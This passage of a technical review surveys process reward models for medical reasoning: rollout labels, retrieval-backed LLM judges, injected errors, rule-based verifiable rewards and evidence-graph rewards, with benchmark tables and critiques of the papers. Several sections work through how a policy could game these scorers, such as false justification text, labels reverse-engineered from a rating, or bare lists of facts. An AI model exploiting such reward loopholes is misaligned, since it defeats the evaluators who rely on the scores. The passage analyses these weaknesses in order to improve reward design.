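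Clinicians also disagree. Wang and colleagues collected preferences from specialists in emergency medicine and in obstetrics and gynaecology, and found that these specialists often differed from internists about a note's length and intended reader. Wang and colleagues ended up reporting results from internists only. Doctors would probably agree more often about whether a reasoning step is correct, but not always, because some steps, such as the Wells item on alternative diagnoses, depend on judgement.

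### Labels from rollouts

A *rollout* is a continuation of a trace from a given step to a final answer. Instead of asking whether the step is right, this method has a model continue from it several times and counts how often the answer comes out right. With $N$ continuations ending in answers $a_1, \ldots, a_N$, and a recorded answer $a^*$, the *soft label* is the share that succeed:

$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*].$$

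The *hard label* is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. The method comes from mathematics and needs no expert or medical text.

Judging a step by whether the model's continuations reach the right answer produces errors in both directions. A sound step can look bad if the model can't solve the rest of a hard question. If the model reaches the right answer in only 10% of attempts, eight continuations will all fail about 43% of the time, and a hard label, which counts a step as correct if any continuation succeeds, will mark the sound step as wrong. A wrong step can also look good because the model later recovers or guesses the answer. Guessing matters more in medicine than in mathematics because so many medical questions are multiple choice.

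Jiang and colleagues used rollouts to build MedS3. They had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters generate traces for 8,000 questions from 16 medical datasets, using *Monte Carlo tree search*. The nodes of the search tree are partial traces, not the decision points of a guideline. The search repeatedly picks a promising node, adds possible next steps and estimates their value. To estimate the value of a step at depth $k$, the team had the model answer the question $\max(3, 15/k)$ times without further reasoning. The step's initial value is the share of correct answers, which the search later averages with the values of the steps that follow.

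From the fifth step onwards, that formula gives only three answers. Blind guessing among five options would get at least one of three right about 49% of the time, so a useless step would often start with a value above zero. The ordinary hard label counts any step with a value above zero as right.

Jiang and colleagues recognised that a wrong step can still lead to a correct answer, and they changed the label to look backwards as well as forwards. If $v_i$ is the value of step $i$, then

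$$y_i = \begin{cases} \lceil v_i - \max(0,\, v_{i-1} - v_{i+1}) \rceil & \text{if } v_i < v_{i-1}, \\ \lceil v_i \rceil & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The brackets mean rounding up, so a positive result becomes 1 and anything else counts as wrong. (The full formula multiplies the penalty by a constant, which the team set to 1.) Suppose the value drops from 0.8 to 0.3 at some step and is 0.4 after the next. The ordinary label is 1, because 0.3 is above zero. The new rule subtracts a penalty of 0.4, the drop from 0.8 to 0.4, and labels the step wrong. If the next step had brought the value back up to 0.7, the penalty would have been 0.1 and the label would have stayed at 1. Jiang and colleagues wanted this leniency so as not to punish a model for reconsidering, but it also means that a false step can still be labelled 1 if the model corrects it quickly.

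*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) targets that kind of error directly. A language model reads each successful continuation and checks whether a later step explicitly retracts the earlier one. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for the earlier step. Neither repair would help with the wrong-branch trace if the recorded answer were "no PE", because no later step retracts step 4.

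On eleven medical benchmarks, the original Llama model averaged 58.98% and the MedS3 policy 68.40%. When the PRM picked the best of 32 traces, the average rose to 73.10%, about 2.3 points higher than the 70.81% from a plain majority vote among 32 answers. The label rule made a large difference, since a PRM with ordinary hard labels reached only 69.98%, which is worse than voting. Jiang and colleagues write that rollout values are not the best way to evaluate an intermediate step, and they want finer labels in future work.

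### Labels from a judge that can look things up

Med-PRM takes its labels from an LLM judge that reads medical documents along with each trace. Yun and colleagues search for these documents in guidelines, medical textbooks, a set of texts on rare diseases, and StatPearls, a library of review articles for clinicians. A label may therefore rest on a textbook rather than a guideline, although they call the rewards "guideline-verified".

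The search query combines the question with a reasoning trace. A retrieval model fetches 100 documents from each of four collections, and a reranking model keeps the best 32. Often not all 32 fit in the PRM's input, which allows only 3,072 tokens of documents, a little over 2,000 words. During training, the query contains a trace that reached the correct answer. At test time nobody knows which traces are correct, so the system picks one at random. If that trace took the wrong branch, the search could return pages about ruling out PE with a D-dimer, and a PRM given those pages might well score the wrong step as correct.

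Yun and colleagues trained the PRM on traces for all 10,178 training questions from MedQA and 500 questions from each of three other sets. They sampled 16 traces per question and limited the number of correct ones so that these didn't far outnumber the wrong ones. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then labelled every step 0 or 1, using the documents, the question, the recorded answer and the trace. The labelling cost about $20. The PRM, another 8-billion-parameter Llama model, learned to predict these labels from the same inputs without the recorded answer.

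The judge's instructions describe the traces as "wrong solutions" and require a 0 whenever the explanation doesn't match the recorded answer. Knowing the answer helps a judge find where a trace went wrong. It helps much less when a trace reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, and a reward based only on the answer already scores those traces wrongly. The training data included traces with correct answers, but Yun and colleagues don't describe separate instructions for grading them.

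They tested the PRM by sampling 64 traces per question and choosing an answer in two ways. *Best-of-64* takes the answer from the trace with the highest score. The *weighted vote* groups the traces by answer, adds up each group's scores and takes the answer with the highest total. The results on the four-option version of MedQA were as follows.

| Policy (accuracy, %) | Single answer | Majority vote | Best-of-64 | Weighted vote |
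|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.79 | 74.86 | 76.98 | 78.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training on Med-PRM's choices | 67.22 | 75.02 | 76.76 | 79.18 |
| UltraMedical-8B | 67.51 | 75.63 | 76.42 | 79.87 |
| Meerkat-8B | 66.65 | 76.04 | 79.95 | 80.35 |

Going from a single Meerkat answer to the weighted vote gives the largest gain, 13.7 points. Most of that comes from sampling 64 answers and taking the most common one. The PRM adds a useful 3.4 to 4.3 points to a majority vote.

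The second row of the table shows the results when Yun and colleagues used the PRM to improve the policy. They kept the traces with the highest minimum scores and trained Llama to imitate them. The average single-answer score over all seven benchmarks fell from 64.76% to 62.86%, while the majority-vote score rose from 70.03% to 70.82%. The PRM was good at choosing answers, but it produced no clear improvement when it chose the training examples. The policy was trained by imitation, not reinforcement learning, so we should be cautious about the result. Still, it is a reason not to treat the best-of-64 results as evidence about training.

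Yun and colleagues also compared PRMs trained on different labels. Each PRM selected from the same 64 Llama traces, and the figures are averages over the seven benchmarks.

| Source of labels (accuracy, %) | Best-of-64 | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rollout labels | 67.49 | 70.64 |
| Soft rollout labels | 68.99 | 70.99 |
| MedS3's PRM | 68.79 | 70.91 |
| Judge with documents (Med-PRM) | 72.39 | 72.67 |

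A majority vote without a PRM scored 70.03%, higher than any of the three rollout-based PRMs when they were used to pick a single trace. The MedS3 PRM was one of the three, although it had beaten voting in the tests by Jiang and colleagues. It probably did worse here because it was trained on traces like those of its own policy model and was now scoring traces from a different model.

It's hard to say how much of Med-PRM's lead comes from the documents. The PRM probably learned some medical knowledge from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scores 87.5% on MedQA by itself, far above any of these small models. A version without documents already beat the rollout PRMs, and adding documents improved it further.

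To compare the judge with clinicians, Yun and colleagues chose three easy and three hard questions from the training set, with five traces for each. The two students labelled every step independently, and the physician settled the final labels. On the easy questions, the judge's labels correlated at 0.74 with the human labels, compared with 0.70 for hard rollout labels and 0.64 for soft ones. On the hard questions, the judge's correlation was 0.71, while those of the rollout labels fell to 0.31 and 0.34. This fits the argument that rollouts undervalue sound steps when the model can't reach the correct answer. But 180 steps from six questions is a very small sample. The comparison also tested the judge, which had seen the recorded answers, so it doesn't measure how well the finished PRM agrees with clinicians without seeing the answer.

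The paper's two worked cases are somewhat encouraging. In one, a trace claims that posterior urethral valves, a blockage in a male fetus's urinary tract, cause excess amniotic fluid. According to a retrieved document, they cause too little, and Med-PRM's scores drop sharply at that step. The claim is false for every patient, so a good reference page is enough to refute it. To catch the D-dimer step in the wrong-branch trace, the PRM would have to connect the page's condition about low-risk patients with this patient's Wells total, and neither case tests that ability.

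A team could also pool labels from different sources. *DC-W2S* (2026), which trains a PRM for biology questions, combines labels from an LLM judge given three different prompts with rollout labels from several models, then uses the majority label. This should remove errors that only one source makes, but it won't remove errors that the sources share. For example, a judge and a rollout could both label a wrong step as correct if it is plausible and the right answer follows it.

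### Labels from errors put in on purpose

Someone who adds an error to a reasoning trace known to be correct can label exactly which step is wrong. *VersaPRM* (2025) used a language model to add errors to traces in many subjects, producing 73,829 wrong steps of five kinds. One kind misreads information in the question, much like a clinical step that ignores the patient's details.

Wang and colleagues applied the idea to clinical notes that a language model writes from a conversation between doctor and patient. They used the "Assessment and Plan" section, which lists the patient's problems and what the doctor intends to do about each. Each problem heading and each sentence under it is a step. They also added steps that contain no text and only carry a label for whether a problem, or the whole note, is complete. Without these, a short note could score well by leaving things out. A pathway reward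 has the same difficulty, because a trace that never mentions kidney function contains no wrong sentence about it to penalize.

The training set had 1,272 conversations. For each one, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a pool of faulty sentences, and the team swapped some of them into the reference note. Some had a wrong detail, such as a follow-up in six months instead of one. Others introduced things nobody had mentioned, or were too vague to be useful. The team also deleted sentences or whole problems at random, and replaced some correct sentences with paraphrases. The paraphrases probably kept the PRM from learning to detect rewriting instead of errors, since every rewritten sentence would otherwise have been an error.

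The PRM picked out the reference note from the damaged ones in 98.8% of cases. Among three notes written by a model, it agreed with the physicians' preference 56.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge and 33% for guessing. These are different tasks, since a preference involves style as well as accuracy. But the same procedure produced the errors in the 98.8% test and in the training set, so that result mainly shows that the PRM had learned to find that kind of error, which may look quite different from a policy's own errors.

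Surprisingly, the choice of loss also affected agreement with physicians. When Wang and colleagues trained the model to predict only the plus and minus signs, as in the formula for Med-PRM, agreement was 37.5%. When they also trained it to predict the words of the note, agreement rose to 55.0%. They suggest that a model judges notes better if it also learns to write them. Both figures come from the same 80 cases that the team used to choose the best version of each model, so the true gap could be smaller.

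### Labels from a radiologist's report

Thomas, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports*, labelled generated sentences by comparing them with radiologists' reports. They used a model called MAIRA-2 to generate findings from chest X-rays, then split the text into sentences. Another program, RadNLI, tested whether any sentence in the radiologist's report implied the generated one. They labelled the generated sentence 1 if it did and 0 otherwise. This produced roughly 200,000 labelled examples without any new human work.

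RadNLI is right about 80% of the time on its own test set. The scheme also wrongly assigns a label of 0 whenever the model correctly describes something the radiologist didn't bother to mention, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge.

The smaller PRM, which has half a billion parameters, agreed with the labels for 75% of sentences. It ranked a correct sentence above a wrong one 83% of the time, compared with 82% for the best earlier method, which uses the internal states of the model that wrote the report. The gap was much wider on reports from a different model, where the PRM scored 73% and the earlier method scored 41%, which is worse than chance.

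This PRM takes only text as input: the reason for the scan, the technique, any mention of earlier scans, and the report's sentences so far. It therefore can't check a sentence such as "no pneumothorax" (no air around the lung) against the X-ray. It can only estimate how likely the sentence is to be true, given the rest of the text and what such reports usually contain.

A plausibility score can still be useful. Discarding the 10% of reports with the lowest mean scores raised a measure of clinical accuracy from 0.329 to 0.344. For this filtering, the mean and the geometric mean worked better than the minimum. But when Thomas and colleagues generated 128 reports per X-ray and took the one with the highest mean score, clinical accuracy was only 0.308, though the sampling settings may explain some of the drop. Accuracy rose to 0.357 when they grouped the reports by their findings and chose from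 the group with the highest total score. The PRM was more reliable when many reports had to agree than when one report only had to score highest, and a policy trained with reinforcement learning is in the second situation.

### Labels from a decision tree

A decision tree could supply labels without a judge, a rollout or a reference text. Suppose a patient's only Wells points are 3 for having no likelier diagnosis and 1.5 for a heart rate of 112. Her total is 4.5, so PE is likely and she needs a scan. If her heart rate were 88 instead, her total would be 3, and she wouldn't need the scan if her D-dimer was negative. The step "her D-dimer is negative, so we can leave out the scan" is therefore wrong at a heart rate of 112 and right at 88. Because the step is worded the same way in both examples, a PRM has to take the heart rate into account to judge both correctly.

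The other option is to keep the patient and flip a branch. The woman with the hip replacement has a Wells score of 7.5, so the condition "Wells of 4 or fewer" is false. If we set it to true, the program checks her D-dimer, which is negative, and returns "consider other diagnoses". Writing out this run in words gives the wrong-branch trace, and we know which step is wrong because we flipped it. Had her D-dimer been positive, the wrong branch would have led to the scan anyway. The flipped step would still get a 0, but rollouts would almost certainly miss the error because the final answer is right.

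Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, do nearly this for logic puzzles. They start with a chain of reasoning that a theorem prover has verified and insert an error at one step. The prover then recomputes the later steps so that they follow from the error. For most error types, it also checks whether the altered step follows from the steps before it, and rejects the example if it does. A language model turns the original and altered chains into ordinary prose, using the same names and background so that they differ as little as possible apart from the error.

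The benefit was modest. With eight candidate answers per question, the average accuracy of a Llama model rose from 52.8% to 59.1%, and that of a Qwen model from 56.7% to 61.5%. For Qwen, an existing model adapted to mathematics had already reached 61.0%. Chi and Wang also tested general-purpose models on 100 of their chains. GPT-5 classified 87% of individual steps correctly but found the first wrong step in only 58% of chains. Gemini 3.1, the best model they tried, reached 94% and 83%. An error seems to be harder to find when later steps follow consistently from it.

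Very little work in medicine seems to take step labels from a guideline's decision tree. The survey of the field in *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) describes supervision from clinical reports, reward models that write out their assessments, a model's reflections on its own reasoning, and retrieved guidelines, as in Med-PRM, none of which uses such labels. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) does use paths derived from guidelines, but to generate candidate paths, not as right-or-wrong labels for a PRM.

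This is a bit surprising, since the executed paths and counterfactual questions in MedGuideX already provide most of the parts. Shen and colleagues used them to train the policy rather than a scorer.

Labels from trees would inherit the trees' mistakes, and a step from a different but equally valid path would get a 0. A tree also can't label steps it doesn't contain, such as judging whether a patient's chest pain sounds muscular. And if the same language model words all the examples, the PRM may do well on them but less well on steps worded by a real policy. Even so, the labels would depend on this patient's findings, while labels based on a retrieved page or a final answer that happened to be correct might not.

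## Checking steps by rule or against an evidence graph

If a decision tree can label steps, a program can also score them directly, without a trained PRM. The policy only has to state each step's result in a form the program can read. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) trained a policy this way and called the method Verifiable Process Reward Models (VPRMs). Despite the name, the scorer is a rule check with no learned parameters.

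In their medical task, which involves no patients, the policy reads a clinical trial report and judges how far flaws in the trial could have distorted its result. The other two studies in this section use hospital records and diagnostic benchmarks. None of the three tested a policy on live clinical decisions.

### Rating the risk of bias in a trial

A systematic review combines the trials on a medical question, and its authors rate each trial's *risk of bias* as low, moderate or high. They do this separately for several domains, such as randomisation, blinding and missing data. Pronesti and colleagues worked with nine domains. For each one they set out a short list of questions, the permitted answers and a rule that turns the answers into a rating. The rule for randomisation runs as follows:

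1. Does the paper report how randomisation was done? If not, the risk is moderate.
2. Was the method truly random? If not, the risk is high.
3. Could anyone have predicted the sequence? If so, the risk is moderate.
4. Is an imbalance between the groups at the start likely? If so, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.

For each question, the policy writes the name of the step, some free text and then a label of a word or two, such as "random". After the last step it gives the rating. The program compares the names and labels with a reference. If $s_t$ is the name of step $t$, $\hat{\ell}_t$ is its label and stars mark the reference versions, the step earns

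$$r_t = w^n_t\, s^n_t(s_t, s^\star_t) + w^l_t\, s^l_t(\hat{\ell}_t, \ell^\star_t).$$

The two scores lie between 0 and 1, and the team fixes the weights $w$ in advance. The reward for the whole trace adds up the steps and includes an answer reward for the final rating:

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t + r_{\text{label}}.$$

The policy was the open model Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 3,425 ratings, mostly with GRPO and 16 traces per question. The main test was CochraneForest, which has 1,846 ratings from 48 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for strict review methods. Most of the training papers came from a dataset that the same group described in *Enhancing Study-Level Inference from Clinical Trial Papers via Reinforcement Learning-Based Numeric Reasoning* (2025). That dataset excludes every study in CochraneForest, so the policy is less likely to have been trained on the test papers.

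| Reward during training | Accuracy, % | Macro-F1, % |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.9 | 31.6 |
| Answer reward only | 81.5 | 70.2 |
| Answer reward and Med-PRM | 76.8 | 53.4 |
| Answer reward and an LLM judge | 78.2 | 56.1 |
| Answer reward and step names | 83.1 | 71.8 |
| Answer reward, step names and labels | 87.9 | 76.7 |
| Step names and labels, no answer reward | 40.2 | 35.3 |

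(Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the three ratings, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one.)

The full reward yields accuracy 6.4 points higher than the answer reward. A quarter of the gain comes from naming the right steps in the right order, and the rest from checking the labels.

Both learned scorers did worse than the answer reward alone. These results, from Pronesti and colleagues' own table, contradict their claim that the scorers "substantially improve over outcome-only training". Macro-F1 fell much more than accuracy, which suggests that the policy neglected the rarer ratings. The comparison between rules and learned scorers isn't fair, though, because the rule check had a reference label for every step, while the scorers, as described, had to assess the steps without one. Med-PRM was also trained on exam-style questions, and here it had to score reasoning about trial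 papers that average over 12,000 tokens.

The last row of the table is odd. If the policy had learned to give the right labels, the rule would turn them into the right rating, so accuracy should have been high even without an answer reward. Either the policy didn't learn the labels, or it learned them but gave ratings that didn't follow from them. We can't tell which, because the results don't include the accuracy of the labels. In the second case, an easy fix would be to have the program work out the rating from the labels.

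Pronesti and colleagues also offer a proof that training favours correct traces. GRPO reinforces a trace according to its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p$ be the share of traces that are correct, and let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_i$ be the average rewards of correct and incorrect traces. In a large group, the expected advantage of a correct trace is

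$$\frac{\mu_c - \big(p\mu_c + (1-p)\mu_i\big)}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p)(\mu_c - \mu_i)}{\sigma}.$$

This is positive whenever correct traces earn more reward on average than incorrect ones. The proof assumes that they do, but this is hard to ensure. The same guarantee would hold for a trained PRM that met this assumption.

### Do the steps lead to the rating?

Pronesti and colleagues measured *coherence*, the share of cases in which the policy's rating is the one that its own labels imply. If $D$ is the rule that turns labels into a rating and $\hat{r}_i$ is the policy's rating for case $i$, the case counts as coherent when

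$$\hat{r}_i = D(\hat{\ell}_{i,1}, \ldots, \hat{\ell}_{i,T}).$$

The policy trained with the full reward was coherent in 89.5% of cases. Large models without this training were coherent in between 36.2% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 50.7% (Llama 3.1 405B) of cases.

The paper doesn't report the coherence of the policy trained on the answer reward alone, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the step reward and how much from training on the task at all. The published numbers are also inconsistent. A policy that is right in 87.9% of cases and coherent in 89.5% must be both in at least 77.4%, but the paper reports 75.0%. The figures may come from different runs, so it is safer to read them as approximate.

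### Where the correct labels come from

Cochrane's reviewers published ratings, but the datasets did not include answers to these questions. Pronesti and colleagues therefore had Llama 3.1 405B write the reference labels. They gave the model the paper, the published rating and an instruction to justify that rating. The "verifiable" part of the method is the comparison between two labels, one of which is a language model's output rather than a reviewer's answer.

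Two master's students in language processing checked 20 of the reference traces. They found that every trace followed a valid path and that 96.7% of the labels were right, with about two wrong labels in the sample. That is encouraging, but we can't learn much about nine domains from 20 traces.

A model that already has the rating can also work backwards from it to the labels. In the randomisation rule, only one set of labels leads to a low rating: reported, random, unpredictable and no imbalance. For a trial with a low rating, the labels therefore add no information to the rating. A policy could earn full marks on all these trials by writing the same four labels whenever it predicts a low rating, without finding any of the facts in the paper. The labels are more informative for the other ratings, because a high risk can come from a non-random method or from an imbalance between the groups.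 The reward is then only as accurate as Llama's choice between these two causes.

The ratings are also uncertain. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared two sets of ratings of the same physical therapy trials using kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.62 for how trials generated their random sequence, but the median across domains was 0.19, and kappa for the overall rating was 0.02. A policy that matches Cochrane's ratings 88% of the time has probably learned some of its reviewers' habits as well as the principles for rating trials.

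Human reviewers also have more freedom than the program. Pronesti and colleagues attribute their rules to RoB 2, the revised version of Cochrane's tool. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* describes a tool with five domains and algorithms that support the reviewer's assessment. The VPRM version has nine domains and its own labels, and it always follows its rules.

Without reference labels, a program can still check whether the labels in a trace lead to its rating under the rule, because this needs only the trace and the rule. But a policy could pass this check by picking a rating first and then filling in labels that lead to it. It is better to start from cases whose correct steps are known, such as the artificial patients that Shen and colleagues generated from executable guideline functions.

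### What the program leaves unread

The step reward doesn't depend on the free text between a step's name and its label, so the policy can write anything there. Suppose, for example, we built a similar check for suspected pulmonary embolism (PE). The first step would be to decide whether the Wells score makes PE likely or unlikely. For a patient in the "likely" group, the second would be to check whether anything rules out CTPA, and the policy would then name the next action.

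This check would catch the invented wrong-branch trace about the woman with the hip replacement. After the label "likely", the next step in the reference is obstacles to CTPA, but the next step in the trace is the D-dimer, so the step name is wrong. The trace's conclusion also contradicts its first label.

Suppose a trace about the same woman reads: "She has active cancer and is coughing up blood, and her heart rate is normal. Answer: likely." All three findings are false, but the step earns full reward because the label is right. A step with no explanation would also earn full reward, as would one that argues for "unlikely" and then gives the label "likely". The program can check that the label matches the reference and, with a coherence check, that the conclusion follows from the labels, but it can't check that the text justifies the label. A doctor would read that text to decide whether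 to trust the answer.

A verifier can skip the reasoning prose by design. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) proposes checking each intermediate product against specified inputs "without evaluating the full reasoning narrative". This keeps the check simple enough to be reliable.

*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to check more of the text. SFT first teaches the policy a predictable format. A verifier then extracts individual claims from the trace and compares each one with the truth. In our example, the verifier would extract "she has active cancer" as a separate claim and find that the patient's record contradicts it. This only works where the truth about each claim is known, and true claims may still fail to support the conclusion.

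### Valid steps from wrong values

A step can follow correctly from the one before it and still be wrong because the first value was wrong. The patient with a heart rate of 112 scores 1.5 points for it and 3 for having no likelier diagnosis. If a trace records her heart rate as 88 by mistake, it will apply every rule correctly but reach the wrong branch, with a total of 3 points, PE classified as unlikely and a D-dimer requested.

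Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025), in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, measured *derivation correctness* and *value correctness* separately. Derivation correctness is whether each step follows from the previous ones under the guideline's rule, and value correctness is whether the result matches the patient's real data. The coherence measure for VPRMs checks derivation, while the comparison with reference labels checks values.

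Staniek and colleagues used consensus scores from intensive care. One of them, SOFA, rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds the ratings. A program can calculate the scores from hospital measurements, so the team generated complete reference chains from MIMIC-III, a public database of patient records, without needing a clinician or language model to label individual steps. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 15,000 examples, using SFT without reinforcement learning. The other models received the rules and one worked example in the prompt.

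The table shows how often each model got the SOFA total right. The model is given the measurements needed for the first day's total, but it must forecast those for the second day.

| SOFA total, % correct | Day 1, derivation | Day 1, value | Day 2, derivation | Day 2, value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Me-LLaMA 8B, prompted | 77.7 | 7.6 | 76.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 89.3 | 23.6 | 86.8 | 17.6 |
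| Qwen 27B, prompted | 80.0 | 44.1 | 84.9 | 21.9 |
| Llama 8B after SFT | 100.0 | 97.9 | 100.0 | 20.3 |

On the first day, the 70-billion-parameter model added up its organ scores correctly in 89% of cases but had the right total in only 24%, because the scores it added were usually wrong. A reward for valid derivations would have given that final step nearly full marks.

Training on the reference chains fixed this for the first day but did little for the second. The trained model's derivation of whether a patient would develop sepsis was also perfect, but its F1 score for the actual outcome was 0.254. The low score partly reflects how hard forecasting is, since a standard statistical method that skips the reasoning reached only 0.300 to 0.332. Even so, a doctor who read one of these traces would find no faulty step and might trust the forecast too much.

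Staniek and colleagues also changed the organ scores for patients with certain chronic diseases or treatments, following published exceptions to the SOFA rules. The trained model still got the first-day total right in 97.9% of cases, compared with 40.7% for the best prompted model. A reference path can therefore include justified departures from a guideline if someone writes them down. The team excluded guidelines that depend on clinical judgement, imaging or descriptions of symptoms, which would rule out the Wells item on alternative diagnoses.

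### Scoring a trace against a graph of evidence

Most diagnostic cases have no fixed list of questions, so a program can't prescribe which steps the policy should write. *MedCEG* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy reason in ordinary prose and compares that reasoning with a graph of the evidence for the case. The graph's nodes are medical concepts, and each link is a *triplet* of subject, relation and object, such as "biopsy, confirms diagnosis of, invasive ductal carcinoma".

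Mu and colleagues built the graph from one model's explanations of known answers, not from a guideline. They collected difficult questions from exams and published cases, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rationale for each, and kept only the rationales that reached the recorded answer. Three other language models then extracted triplets from these rationales, and a triplet entered the graph if at least two of the three found it. When the team compared 1,000 rationales with the papers behind the cases, an LLM judge found that the rationales contained about 82% of the key evidence.

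To reduce this to a *Critical Evidence Graph*, a model picks the node closest in meaning to the correct answer, and a program works backwards to collect everything that leads to it. The program then deletes shortcuts, such as a direct link from A to C when the graph also links A to B and B to C. Working backwards also removes much of the reasoning that rules out other diagnoses. A link such as "clear X-ray, argues against, pneumonia" ends at pneumonia, so unless something connects pneumonia to the answer, the link disappears and a policy would earn nothing from this reward for considering pneumonia.

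During reinforcement learning, GPT-OSS-120B extracts a second graph $\tilde{G}$ from the policy's trace. The reward compares this with the critical graph $G^*$ in three ways. *Node coverage* takes each of the $n$ concepts $u_1, \ldots, u_n$ in the critical graph, finds the most similar concept $v$ in the trace, and averages the similarities:

$$R_{\text{node}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{v}\, \text{sim}(u_i, v).$$

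The similarity comes from a model that represents each phrase as a list of numbers, so two phrases can match without sharing words. *Structural correctness* is the share of reference triplets that also appear in the trace:

$$R_{\text{struct}} = \frac{1}{|G^*|}\sum_{t^* \in G^*} \mathbf{1}[t^* \in \tilde{G}].$$

*Chain completeness* takes the triplets that the trace got right, finds the largest connected group among them, $C_{\max}$, and divides its size by the number of reference triplets:

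$$R_{\text{chain}} = \frac{|C_{\max} \cap G^*|}{|G^*|}.$$

These make up the process reward, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The total reward is 0.3 times the process reward, plus 0.6 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format.

Mu and colleagues first used SFT to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on traces written from the graphs, then applied GRPO.

| Accuracy, % | MedQA | MedBullets | MedCase | MMLU, health | MMLU-Pro, health | DiagnosisArena |
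|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 61.59 | 44.48 | 16.83 | 73.00 | 51.71 | 35.63 |
| After SFT | 71.96 | 59.09 | 28.65 | 80.44 | 57.82 | 47.54 |
| After GRPO | 75.41 | 63.64 | 31.55 | 81.18 | 62.22 | 50.16 |

SFT added an average of 10.4 points over the six benchmarks, and reinforcement learning added another 3.1. (The paper prints different averages. It gives 58.59 for the final model on the first three benchmarks, but those scores average 56.87.) Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating traces that stronger models had helped write. The graph reward seems responsible for much of the rest, since Mu and colleagues report that GRPO with the answer reward alone brought only marginal gains over SFT.

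They also had three language models grade the reasoning in 2,000 correctly answered cases from each of several medical models. MedCEG averaged 8.64 out of 10, and the next best model averaged 7.89. Human experts came within half a point of the automatic grades in 73.6% of the evaluations they repeated. However, one grader had helped to extract the training graphs, and the appendix lists another as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the original rationales. The grades may therefore be biased towards a style of reasoning that came from the graders themselves.

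### Listing the right facts without using them

Node coverage rewards a trace for mentioning the right concepts, however it uses them. The other two terms should limit this. To work out how far, suppose the critical graph for the woman with the hip replacement has seven concepts: recent surgery, previous thrombosis, fast heart rate, no likelier diagnosis, Wells score, "PE likely" and CTPA. It has six links. The first four concepts each lead to the Wells score, which leads to "PE likely", which leads to CTPA.

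The table shows how four invented traces score against this graph. For simplicity, a concept counts as 1 if the trace mentions it and 0 if it doesn't. The real similarity score would also give partial credit for related terms.

| Invented trace | Concepts | Links | Largest connected group | Process reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, answer CTPA | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
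| Bare list of all seven concepts, answer CTPA | 7 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Wrong branch, answer "no PE" | 5 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Sound reasoning, then "but the D-dimer is negative, so no PE" | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

A bare list of facts earns only half the process reward because it gets no credit for links between them. A policy therefore has an incentive to connect its facts, but a list with no inferences still loses only 0.15 of the total reward if its answer is right.

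The wrong-branch trace earns more process reward than the list. It adds up the Wells score correctly, and those four links form a connected group even though they never reach the conclusion. The chain term counts links as connected regardless of their direction, and it doesn't require the group to include the answer.

In the last trace, the policy reasons soundly and then discards its conclusion without losing any process reward. All three terms measure how much of the reference appears in the trace, and none subtracts for what the trace adds. A false statement therefore lowers the reward only if it changes the answer. Penalising every extra link would be a poor solution, because many extra links in a real trace would be true and useful.

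The extraction step may further weaken the terms for links. In their instructions for building the graphs, Mu and colleagues tell the model to add "missing, but clinically essential" steps and to keep hypothetical relationships. They describe using the same extraction procedure on the policy's traces. If the instructions are also the same, the extractor could supply the links that a bare list lacks, and the policy would earn credit for reasoning it never wrote.

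The chain term still helped in practice, since removing it lowered average accuracy by 1.97 points on the first three benchmarks and 1.31 on the others, more than removing either of the other two terms. The effect is surprisingly large for a term that can contribute at most 0.06 to the total reward. But accuracy can't show whether the policy had begun to list facts or add false ones. Finding out would require running the scorer on traces like the four above and checking how much reward each one gets.

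## Allowing for several valid pathways

The rule checks and the evidence graph each compare a trace with a single reference, so a policy that reaches the right decision by another sound route loses reward for steps a clinician would accept. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (Gaurav Bhatt and Marinka Zitnik, October 2026) describes GUIDER, which tries to avoid this by comparing each trace with several candidate paths. GUIDER rewards agreement only if the final answer is correct. The evidence for it is clinical but comes mainly from multiple-choice questions about cancer, and an LLM judge graded most of the rest.

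### Two guidelines for one blood test

Bhatt and Zitnik illustrate the problem with the question of when clinicians should use a high-sensitivity troponin test for chest pain. The test detects very low blood levels of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Clinicians use it when they suspect an acute coronary syndrome, such as a heart attack or unstable angina.

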